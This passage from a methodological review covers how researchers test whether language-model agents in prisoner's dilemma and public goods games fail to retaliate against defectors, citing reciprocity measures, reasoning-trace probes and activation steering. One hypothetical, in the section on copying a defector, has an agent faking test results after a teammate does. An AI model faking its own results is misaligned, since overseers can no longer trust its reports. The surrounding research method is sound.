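To detect either mistake, the experimenter should change the payoffs as well as ask the agent about the rules. An agent that can answer questions, such as a language model, may correctly say that contributing loses points and then play as if it didn't. The change should be large enough that an agent that understands the payoffs has to change its move. For example, if the return per token rises from 0.4 to 1.2, the contributor gains 0.2 points on each token, and a selfish agent should go from contributing nothing to contributing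 everything. An agent that contributes 10 tokens in both games evidently isn't using the return to decide.

In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) doubled the return on each contributed token from 0.4 to 0.8 in a game with a single decision, and average contributions barely changed. The higher return cut the contributor's loss on each token from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubled what the others gained, so a kind person who weighed the two should have given more. Struwe and colleagues argue that confusion doesn't explain this, but the result is still a reason not to treat the size of a contribution as a measure of how much someone cares about the others.

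### What counts as a computer partner for a program

Telling a program that its partners are programs doesn't reproduce the control. In the human experiments, players told that their partners were computers understood that nobody would receive the partners' earnings and that the partners wouldn't respond to their choices. Scripted partners already don't respond to the player's choices. To ensure that nobody receives their earnings, the experimenter has to discard their points, and what an agent should do then depends on the reward it trained on.

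An agent trained only on its own score was never rewarded for its partners' points, so contributing in a one-round game is a mistake whoever its partners are. For an agent trained on the group's total score, a token in the pot is worth 0.4 × (1 + *m*), where *m* is the number of partners whose points still count.

| Partners whose points count | Value of a token in the pot | Better move |
| --- | --- | --- |
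| 0 | 0.4 | Keep it |
| 1 | 0.8 | Keep it |
| 2 | 1.2 | Contribute it |
| 3 | 1.6 | Contribute it |

The agent needs an input that marks which partners' points count, and this marker has to vary across its training games. Some combinations of *m* and the return should also stay out of training, so that the agent can't pass by memorising the right move for each.

All three partners can also be scripted defectors. An agent that contributes when the defectors' points count and stops when they don't has understood the payoffs, and it tolerates the defectors because its training reward includes their scores. An agent that contributes in both cases is misreading the payoffs or following a habit, so its contributions aren't evidence of forgiveness. Changing the return on contributions can help distinguish misreading from habit, because an agent acting on habit should ignore the change, while one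 that has only misjudged the size of the return may still respond.

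## Language models facing fixed opponents and free riders

An experimenter should check that an agent fails to retaliate before asking why. Most language models withdraw cooperation from a partner that defects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. All 25 models played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting, and 16 also played each other. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves, gave the number of rounds and named the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. Affonso counted how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected.

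| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Contrast (points) | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 | Unconditional defector |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 | Anti-reciprocator |

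"Contrast" here refers to the retaliation contrast for withdrawal. Of the 25 models, ten are strict reciprocators, three are grudge-holders, three are unconditional defectors, and one, LLaMA 3.3 70B, is an anti-reciprocator. The other eight reciprocate, but less sharply than the strict reciprocators.

All 25 models defected at least 75% of the time after a defection. GPT-5 Nano ranked third by this raw rate, at 99%, but it defected against cooperators at nearly the same rate. LLaMA 3.3 70B defected 78% of the time after a defection and 86% after cooperation. Both models rarely cooperated with anyone, so neither is a passive cooperator.

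The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is less certain. Affonso compares the grudge-holders to Grim, the strategy that never forgives, because they almost never cooperate right after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does so either. Grim and tit-for-tat differ in how they respond after the partner returns to cooperating, and these rates account for only the previous round. The counts are also small for the most capable models, which played each game once against each opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181.

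Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and final round, when opponents could no longer respond. Its retaliation contrast in that round is zero because it defected against every opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. A test for retaliation should leave out the final round or analyse it separately.

A result for one model may not hold for its successor. The contrast is 49 points for GPT-4o Mini, an older small model from OpenAI, and 1 point for the much newer GPT-5 Nano.

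### The partner's last move and the agent's own

An agent can show a large contrast without responding to its partner. For example, an agent might ignore its partner and repeat its own last move 90% of the time. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the partner's last move copies the agent's move from one round earlier. The agent's next move matches that earlier move 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the agent cooperates in 82% of rounds after its partner cooperates and 18% after its partner defects. Its contrast is 64 points, about the same as that of several strict reciprocators.

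Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the first round of every game but stopped cooperating with defectors, so it can't have been only repeating its own earlier moves. For models with a less clear-cut record, the experimenter needs to separate the influence of the model's own earlier moves from that of its opponent's moves.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, do this with four cooperation rates, one for each outcome of the previous round. With the agent's own move named first, *p*(CD) is how often it cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. The four rates give three contrasts:

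- reciprocity = [*p*(CC) + *p*(DC) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DD)] / 2
- persistence = [*p*(CC) + *p*(CD) − *p*(DC) − *p*(DD)] / 2
- matching = [*p*(CC) + *p*(DD) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DC)] / 2

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move on the agent's next move, and persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move. Matching is the tendency to cooperate after rounds in which both players made the same move. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the others, while Pavlov scores 1 on matching alone.

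An agent that cooperates at rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 after CC, CD, DC and DD has a reciprocity of (0.9 + 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.2, a persistence of (0.9 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.6 and a matching of 0. It cooperates 20 percentage points less often after its partner defects, regardless of its own previous move.

A common shortcut compares only the two kinds of round in which the players made different moves. The agent's own last move differs between them as well as its partner's, so *p*(CD) − *p*(DC) always equals persistence minus reciprocity. This agent cooperates 70% of the time after being exploited and 30% of the time after exploiting its partner, a difference of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The shortcut therefore makes the agent appear to reward betrayal, even though its reciprocity is positive.

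Han and colleagues applied the decomposition to 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which five models each played a copy of themselves.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |

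In all five models, persistence is larger than reciprocity, though only slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the five still cooperate less after their partner defects.

Some of the persistence may come from pooling the games. Half the agents were told they were cooperative, and half that they were selfish. If one instruction made a model always cooperate and the other made it always defect, the combined data would show a persistence of 1, even though no agent took its own last move into account. Qwen3 235B reacted most strongly to the instruction and had the highest persistence. Calculating the contrasts separately for each instruction would remove this problem.

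### Small models that keep cooperating

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found a clearer failure to withdraw in small open-weight models. The models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents whose chance of cooperating depended on the previous round. Some opponents were generous and others extortionate, meaning they kept a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

One measure, *p*(CC) − *p*(CD), is how much less likely an agent is to cooperate after its partner betrays it than after both cooperate. The agent itself cooperated in both cases, so a tendency to repeat its previous move can't distort the comparison. The difference averaged 0.49 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among ordinary instruction-tuned models, it was only 0.14 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, which cooperated more after a betrayal than after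 mutual cooperation.

Giving in to an extortionate opponent can raise a player's score, because such opponents still reward cooperation. But this doesn't explain the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B well, since it tended to cooperate less with generous opponents, where cooperating also raises the score. A scripted defector would test the explanation more directly, because cooperating with it never raises the score.

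Jung and colleagues also tried a short reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score. With the reminder, the gap between how often Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, cooperated with generous and with extortionate opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The gap grew because the model cooperated more steadily with generous opponents. Its cooperation with extortionate ones collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. So the reminder showed that Qwen3 8B, which could already withdraw cooperation without it, could also sustain cooperation.

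The instruction-tuned model that received the reminder still cooperated more after a betrayal, by 0.18. Short-sightedness is unlikely to explain its passivity, because an agent that cares only about the current round should defect. The model may have misread the history, or read it correctly and kept cooperating, but we can't tell which from its moves alone.

### Who pays to punish

All the responses so far are withdrawals. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied sanctions by adapting a public goods game that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token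 spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

| Players | Chose the sanctioning group | Mean contribution | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
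| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o nearly always joined the sanctioning group but hardly punished anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say this raises doubts about whether language models understand deterrence. But these models had no free riders to deter, since none of their agents ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. In the original experiment, the human groups had free riders at the start, and participants punished them. When a group has no free riders, a low punishment rate doesn't show whether an agent would punish one.

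The payoffs also favour rewards. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so the group loses nothing, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens. An agent that cares about the group's total has reason to punish only if it expects the target to contribute more afterwards.

The o1-mini groups had many free riders, but most members avoided the group where they could have punished them. One agent explained that without sanctions it could earn the most by contributing nothing. Because these agents were free riders themselves, their failure to punish is not a case of cooperators failing to retaliate. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. The o3-mini result at the high reasoning setting comes from a single run.

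The obvious next step is to add a scripted free rider to a group of Llama 3.3 70B agents. The game would also need fixed labels. The experimenters reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so an agent could punish whoever had just contributed little but couldn't tell whether that same agent contributed more in the next round.

### Punishing without knowing whom to blame

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, tests both kinds of retaliation in models from the Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models played the four-player public goods game described in the previous section.

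Teo first used the strategy method, asking each model what it would contribute if the other three each gave a stated amount. The slope of the answers is the number of tokens the model adds for each extra token from the others. It was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.47 to 0.70 for the largest, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Human conditional cooperators typically have slopes of 0.5 to 0.7.

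At those slopes, the largest model contributes 9 to 14 fewer tokens when its partners contribute nothing than when they contribute everything. It can evidently respond to low contributions by contributing less itself. As with people, though, this could come from a mistaken belief that matching the others earns more, and Teo ran no control for this with partners whose earnings don't count.

In another version of the game, agents could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player after seeing what everyone had contributed. Teo reports near-zero correlations (−0.13 to 0.12) between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next. He concludes that the agents lack "retaliatory computation between rounds".

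The set-up can't support that conclusion. The punishment prompts told agents that their targets wouldn't know who had punished them, and the prompts Teo prints don't mention past punishments. An agent that wanted revenge wouldn't have known whom to punish, and may not have known that it had been punished at all. Even an agent willing to retaliate would produce the same result if it couldn't identify its punisher. Telling each agent who had punished it, and by how much, would make this a fair test.

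The correlation also measures revenge for being punished. Teo measures retaliation against free riders separately, using the slope between an agent's contribution and the punishment it receives. For the largest model this slope is −0.25, so punishment falls more heavily on low contributors, as it should. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters the slope is positive, between 0.41 and 0.62, so those models punish generous players more heavily.

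Revenge can't explain all of that misdirected punishment, because the 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models already misdirect it in the first round, before anyone has been punished. These models spend tokens on punishment but direct it at the wrong players, much like the agents with a random defection predictor in Tang and colleagues' ablation. However, the slopes vary a lot with the wording of the prompt, and the software counted any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment. Teo himself treats the targeting result as needing replication.

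### Rules that leave out punishment

Agents might also leave punishment out of the rules they set for themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B met every ten turns to propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members punish each other. The researchers compared the agents' rules with ones that an automated search had evolved for the same games. Under the evolved rules for the public goods game, each agent was to contribute all 10 of its tokens every round and spend 1 token on punishing a player who had contributed less.

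Niranjani and colleagues argue that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members. Several details weaken that reading:

- Only 10 of the 30 runs used the public goods game, the one game with a punishment action. The others were a trading game and a grid world where agents could attack or steal.
- Their examples of rules from the deliberating groups include a 5% penalty for contributing too little. The groups had at least considered sanctions, though not ones that individual members would carry out at their own expense.
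- The prompt for proposing rules asked about gaps in the current rules and about agents being eliminated, but didn't list the available actions. The prompt for the automated search explained what punishment costs and what it does.

An agent may therefore fail to propose punishment because it isn't shown the option. Giving both methods the same description of the game would remove that difference. So would having the group vote on a ready-made punishment rule, because a group that votes the rule down has at least considered it.

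It also isn't clear that the evolved punishment rule improved the results much. The evolved rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combines wealth, survival and lack of conflict, compared with 0.376 for the groups' own rules. But if every agent obeys the instruction to contribute everything, there is nobody to punish. Niranjani and colleagues didn't test the evolved rules without the punishment rule, so the gain could come entirely from the instruction to contribute.

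In one condition, the evolved rules scored worse than the groups' own rules, 0.477 against 0.536. The pot returned only 0.75 tokens in total for each token contributed, so contributing made the group poorer. Under the evolved rules, agents were still supposed to contribute and to punish those who didn't. An agent that declines to punish free riders in that game has a good reason.

### Copying a defector

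An agent can also respond to a defection by defecting itself. For example, if a teammate fakes a test result on a shared project and nobody objects, the agent might start faking its own results.

A test for retaliation measures what an agent does to the defector, so it would miss an agent that copies a teammate's cheating but does nothing to that teammate. The agent's retaliation contrast would be zero, like a pacifist's, even though the defection had changed its behaviour a great deal. The experimenter should therefore also record how the agent treats everyone else and how it does its own work.

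In the prisoner's dilemma, the opposite error is to mistake copying for retaliation, since an agent that copies the last move it saw plays exactly like tit-for-tat. Changing the agent's partner can distinguish the two. After several rounds with a defector, the agent meets a new partner with a visible record of cooperating. A retaliator should cooperate with the new partner, while an agent that has picked up the habit of defecting should defect. Sanctions also help distinguish them, because an agent has to spend tokens to punish a free rider but saves tokens by copying one.

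### The same game in different words

Language models can also change their behaviour when only the description of the game changes. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same factor, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best move unchanged for a player who cares only about the payoffs, but Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%. The other four models' rates shifted by 8 to 24 percentage points, often in different directions.

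The instructions about character were no more dependable. At the two smallest scales, where no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 did so at the larger scales too. An experimenter who tells a model to be selfish to create a retaliator for a positive control could therefore get a model that cooperates more than one told to be cooperative.

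A small wording error in a prompt could make an agent look forgiving. The game stated its payoffs as penalties, so lower numbers were better, but the Arabic and Chinese versions of the prompt told the agent to maximise its reward. If an agent read the numbers as rewards, cooperating would appear to earn more whatever its partner did (10 instead of 6 against a defector, and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator). It would then cooperate with a scripted defector in every round to maximise its own score. Han and colleagues don't show that any model read the game this way, but they treat the five languages as five different prompts.

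The name of a sanction can also affect how much models contribute, though harsher names had no consistent effect. Teo kept the sanction's cost and effect the same and called it a punishment, a deduction, a fee or simply points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions averaged 10.7 tokens when the prompt called it "punishment" and 5.9 when the prompt called it "points". With the 7-billion-parameter model, contributions were highest for "fee", at 16.0 tokens, and lowest for "punishment", at 12.6.

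Broad differences between models may persist even when a game is reworded in a way that would shift a particular rate by many points. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and retold it as a story for two of their models, Llama 3.3 70B still largely sustained cooperation and o1-mini still largely defected.

Two of these studies include Claude Haiku 4.5. In Affonso's data, its responses to cooperation and defection differ by 63 points, while Han and colleagues put its reciprocity at 24 points. The second figure accounts for the model's own last move, but the studies also differ in their opponents, instructions, languages and payoffs, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

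An experimenter can check whether a failure to retaliate depends on the wording by running the same test with several payoff scales, with neutral and loaded names for the moves, and without instructions about character, then calculating the contrast separately for each version. If a model retaliates in some versions but not in others, it is able to retaliate, and the next step is to examine how it interprets the prompts in which it does not.

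## Reading a language model's view of its opponent apart from its move

A language model may cooperate with a defector because it misjudged its opponent, or because it judged correctly but didn't act on that judgement. Its moves look the same either way. But if the model reasons in writing before each move, an experimenter can stop the reasoning partway and ask the model separately who it thinks its opponent is and what its next move is.

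Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open-weight reasoning model. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the first section, in 50 games against each of five opponents with fixed strategies. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat and one played Grim. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the researchers told the model only that there was a 70% chance of another round. They showed it the last ten rounds and never named the opponent's strategy.

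### Two questions after every sentence

The researchers split the reasoning for each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the text off, marked the reasoning as finished and added a multiple-choice question, either about which of the five strategies the opponent is using (the belief probe) or about whether to cooperate or defect (the action probe). They read off the probability the model gave to each option rather than having it write an answer. They also put both questions before the first sentence, when the text included the payoffs and the history but no reasoning.

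In round 14 of one game against the always-cooperator, the model began to favour the right answer around the eleventh sentence, which notes that the opponent has cooperated in almost all rounds. The answer wavered until about sentence 34. Within roughly five more sentences, the probability of defecting shot up. (Defecting is the best reply to a partner that cooperates whatever happens.)

The same order held across the games. The model typically settled its view of the always-defector 29% of the way through its reasoning, its view of tit-for-tat at 88%, and its choice of move at 98%. Shifts in its view of the opponent also predicted later shifts in its move better than the reverse. We would expect this if recognising the opponent drives the choice, although rereading the history could be driving both.

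Tirapongprasert and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran the model over the remaining text and measured how much its word-by-word predictions changed in each later sentence. Neighbouring sentences always affect each other more, so the researchers counted a link only if the change was at least eight times the average for sentences equally far apart. In the round-14 example, deleting the eleventh sentence changed the predictions for later sentences in which the belief settled. This ablation measures a sentence's effect on the rest of the reasoning, but a sentence could have such an effect without affecting the move. Repeating the action probe after each deletion would directly test for an effect on the move.

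### Did the model recognise the defector before reasoning?

The table compares the answers before and after the full reasoning. The last two columns give the average probability of defecting.

| Opponent | Named correctly, before | Named correctly, after | Defects, before | Defects, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defects | 90.6% | 96.0% | 0.342 | 0.936 |
| Always cooperates | 1.7% | 87.8% | 0.271 | 0.833 |
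| Random | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 0.287 | 0.648 |

In the top row, the model correctly named the always-defector nine times out of ten before reasoning, yet it gave defection a probability of only about one in three. It looks as if the model knew it was being exploited but was reluctant to retaliate.

But a model that answered "always defects" to everything would also do very well in that row. The other rows give some reason to suspect this, because before reasoning the model almost never identified the always-cooperator, never identified the random player, and identified Grim only 9.7% of the time. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) guard against this problem by comparing each reading with a predictor that always gives the most common answer. Here such a predictor would be right 20% of the time across the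 five opponents, and the model was right about 30% of the time. So the model did vary its answers, but it wasn't much more accurate than that predictor.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, the share of rounds against other opponents in which the model also answered "always defects". Given the accuracies they do report, the average rate across the four other opponents could be anywhere from zero to about 85%. The poor scores may also come from an ambiguity in the game. As long as both players cooperate, an always-cooperator looks exactly like tit-for-tat, so the model may have been answering "tit-for-tat" whenever the history looked cooperative.

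How often the model calls the always-cooperator an always-defector would show whether the 90.6% in the table reflects recognition, because nothing in that opponent's record resembles defection. If the model did so in about 90% of rounds, the 90.6% would not be evidence of recognition. If it did so in fewer than 5%, the answer "always defects" would be at least 18 times as likely with a real defector as with a cooperator. The rates against tit-for-tat and Grim are less useful, since either can defect for ten rounds in a row and then look like an always-defector. The model's first-round answers are another check, because it has no history yet and so they show what it says by default.

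Even if the model really had recognized its opponent's strategy, the low probability of defecting doesn't have to reflect reluctance. The model learned to answer after reasoning, and the first probe forces it to answer without reasoning. It may not yet have worked out what the opponent's strategy implies for its own score, a calculation that usually comes late in the reasoning. In actual play, where it always reasoned first, the model did defect against the always-defector.

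After reasoning, there is much stronger evidence that the model recognizes its opponent. The model identified the always-cooperator 87.8% of the time, so it mistook this opponent for an always-defector at most 12.2% of the time. But it is now doubtful whether the model retaliates. Reasoning raised the probability of defecting by 59 percentage points against the always-defector and by 56 points against the always-cooperator, so most of the increase is a general shift towards defection. The gap between the two opponents grew only from 7 points to 10.

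An always-cooperator is a harsh comparison, though, because a self-interested player gains by exploiting it. Tit-for-tat is fairer, since cooperating with it earns more in the long run. The gap between the model's defection rates against the always-defector and tit-for-tat grew from about 6 points to 29, so the model did learn something from its reasoning about whom to defect against, but it still defected against tit-for-tat nearly two-thirds of the time.

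### Tit-for-tat mistaken for a defector

Reasoning made the model play worse only against tit-for-tat, where its probability of cooperating, the best reply, fell from 0.713 to 0.352. From the first ten rounds of the games to the last ten, the average probability that the model gave to the right strategy fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues trace this to the history of play. Once the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and the record fills with mutual defection. The model increasingly believes that its opponent always defects, and it defects again. It is then retaliating against a partner that was only responding to the model's own defections. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had favoured the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, it was nearly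 certain of the right answer but gave it up after rereading one of its own earlier defections.

After ten rounds of mutual defection, nothing in the visible history distinguishes tit-for-tat from an always-defector, so believing that the opponent always defects isn't unreasonable in itself. The model could find out by cooperating twice. With a 70% chance of each further round, doing so loses an expected 1.7 points against an always-defector and gains about 3.7 against tit-for-tat. This is worth trying if the model thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its opponent is playing tit-for-tat. A model that thinks the chance is higher than that and still keeps defecting is choosing the wrong move as well as misreading its opponent.

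### Words that never reach the page

Written reasoning can leave things out, so "Unwilling or Unable? What It Shows When Cooperative Agents Fail to Retaliate" also examines the model's internal activations with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change there would affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. It then uses this estimate to turn the layer's activations into a ranked list of words the model is inclined to produce. In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in these lists 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it appeared in the reasoning.

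Words such as "punish", "retaliate" and "vengeance" often appeared in the lists too. In 71% of rounds they appeared there but not in the written text, so an experimenter can't conclude that the idea of punishment played no part just because the transcript doesn't mention it.

Treating these words as a sign of willingness to punish would be just as risky. When the researchers divided each round's reasoning into 40 equal parts, punitive words appeared in 74% of the parts against the random player, 70% against tit-for-tat, 59% against the always-cooperator and 56% against the always-defector. If the words measured an urge to punish defectors, they should not be least common against the opponent that always defects. The researchers connect the words to the prospect of *being* punished, and the words alone don't show who would punish whom. The researchers also didn't remove these concepts from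 the activations to see if the moves changed.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Researchers had already used behaviour alone to separate a model's view of its partner from its move. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. The players score only if they pick the same option. One player gets 10 points for the first option and 7 for the second, and the other gets the reverse. GPT-4's partner was a program that alternated between the options, but GPT-4 kept choosing the one worth 10 points to it, so it scored only every other round.

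Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move to find out whether it had missed the pattern. It predicted correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when they presented the game as one between two other players. When they asked it to predict before each of its own moves, it began to alternate in round 6. GPT-4 could evidently predict its partner's moves but didn't use its predictions to choose its own until it was prompted to predict first.

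The result applies to retaliation only by analogy. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 retaliated against a single defection by never cooperating again, unless the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The journal version of *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) adds an experiment in which 195 people played both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. The prediction step clearly improved coordination in the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no significant difference to people's scores.

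The same procedure could be used on a passive cooperator. If it predicts that a scripted defector will defect again, it has noticed the pattern. If it then starts to retaliate when asked to predict first, it was already able to retaliate but wasn't using what it had noticed. If it predicts correctly and still cooperates, it is more likely to be unwilling to retaliate, but there is another possible explanation.

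A model may predict its opponent's move correctly and still fail to choose a good reply. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) paired Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, with partners that made the same move in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it correctly predicted 97.8% of their moves. The best replies to its predictions would have scored 0.1 points a round below perfect play, but its actual replies scored 0.95 below. Asking it to predict first didn't help, as the shortfall was then 1.10 points.

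Riemer and colleagues also told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do, and it still lost 0.84 points a round. With a reminder to maximise its score it lost 0.77, but when they also removed either the history or the payoff table from the prompt, the loss dropped to between 0.2 and 0.25. An unwilling agent would have no reason to play differently because the prompt was shorter. The long prompt seems to have interfered with a simple calculation. These figures pool partners that always cooperate with partners that always defect, so they measure poor play in general, not just failure to retaliate.

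A model can also play better than its predictions of its opponent would allow, as the 32-billion-parameter sibling of the model in the 2026 study did against single-move partners. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports that training a model to play better against its opponents left its forecasts of their moves less accurate than a constant guess. A wrong answer about the opponent therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to detect a defection, since its play may depend on information that its answers don't reflect.

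Sobotka and colleagues trained a simple linear predictor to estimate an opponent's strategy from the activations of three open-weight models just before each move, rather than from the models' answers. Choosing the best reply to these estimates would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. But a similar predictor that used only the history in the prompt did nearly as well at estimating the strategy. For something as simple as how often an opponent defects, the activations may contain little more than a record of its moves. Finding that record would show that the model has the information, but not that it has drawn any conclusion about its partner.

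### Changing the disposition from inside

If a model seems to recognise defectors but doesn't retaliate, an experimenter can try to change only its disposition, for example through activation steering. The experimenter records the model's activations under two opposite prompts, such as one asking for disagreeable answers and one for agreeable answers, and subtracts the second set from the first. Adding the difference to the model's activations during play pushes it towards the trait in the first prompt. Steering doesn't change any weights, unlike fine-tuning on forward-looking reasoning, which may teach the model something new.

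In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, along the Big Five personality traits. The model then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs. Agreeableness had the largest effect on the measures in the table, which gives medians.

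| Measure | Opponent | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitability: cooperates while the opponent defects | Always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Retaliation: defects in response to a defection | Random | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Forgiveness: cooperates after the opponent returns to cooperating | Random | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The unsteered model retaliated every time, but it also defected after its opponent had returned to cooperating. With steering, it cooperated about 75% of the time in both situations. The random opponent's latest move seemed to make little difference in either condition, so the drop in retaliation from 1.00 to 0.25 looks like a general shift towards cooperation.

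Across whole games, the steered model distinguished more between its opponents. It cooperated in 44% of rounds with the always-defector, and its median defection rate against the always-cooperator was zero. Even when steered toward agreeableness, it could apparently still respond to a partner's overall record, if not to a single move. This is only suggestive, because the medians come from separate sets of games. Ong and colleagues don't make the comparison.

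To test a passive cooperator, the experimenter would steer the other way, towards retaliation. The result would show that the model had the ability all along only if the new retaliation fell on defectors and spared cooperators. More defection alone isn't enough, because the same steering could make the blindfolded agent from the first section defect too. The experimenter adds the same quantity to the activations whatever the partner has done, so the steering carries no information about the partner. If the steered model treats defectors and cooperators differently, it must be using information the network already extracts from the game.

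For example, suppose steering adds a fixed amount to an agent's log-odds of defecting, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of defecting. A reluctant agent starts at −6 after its partner cooperates and at −4 after its partner defects. The blindfolded agent starts at −5 in both cases.

| Amount added | Reluctant agent, after cooperation | Reluctant agent, after defection | Blindfolded agent, after either |
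| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Without steering, both agents would look like pacifists in any test of ordinary length. Moderate steering reveals a retaliation contrast of 46 points in the reluctant agent and none in the blindfolded one. Strong steering hides the difference again because both agents defect almost every time. The experimenter should therefore try several strengths and compare rounds in which the agent's own last move was the same, as with the conditional cooperation rates in the previous section. If no strength produces selective retaliation, the agent may lack the ability, or the experimenter may have steered along the wrong direction.

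Finding the right direction isn't easy. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 towards forgiveness. Another language model rated its answers as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. One was a sanctioning game, in which the model could pay $5 to fine a player $15 for taking an extra $15 from a shared pool. Steering away from a trait was also less reliable than steering towards it, and strong steering either way made the answers less coherent. An experimenter should therefore judge the result by the model's moves, not by how vengeful it sounds. The sanctioning game would also need a version in which the other player took only a fair share, to show whether the model punished selectively.

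Changing the prompt is simpler, but the partner still has to defect for retaliation to show. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 characters to play, including one who retaliates if betrayed. Their partner was another language model, which cooperated readily. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and the partner seldom exploited anyone, so the vengeful character had few betrayals to retaliate against.

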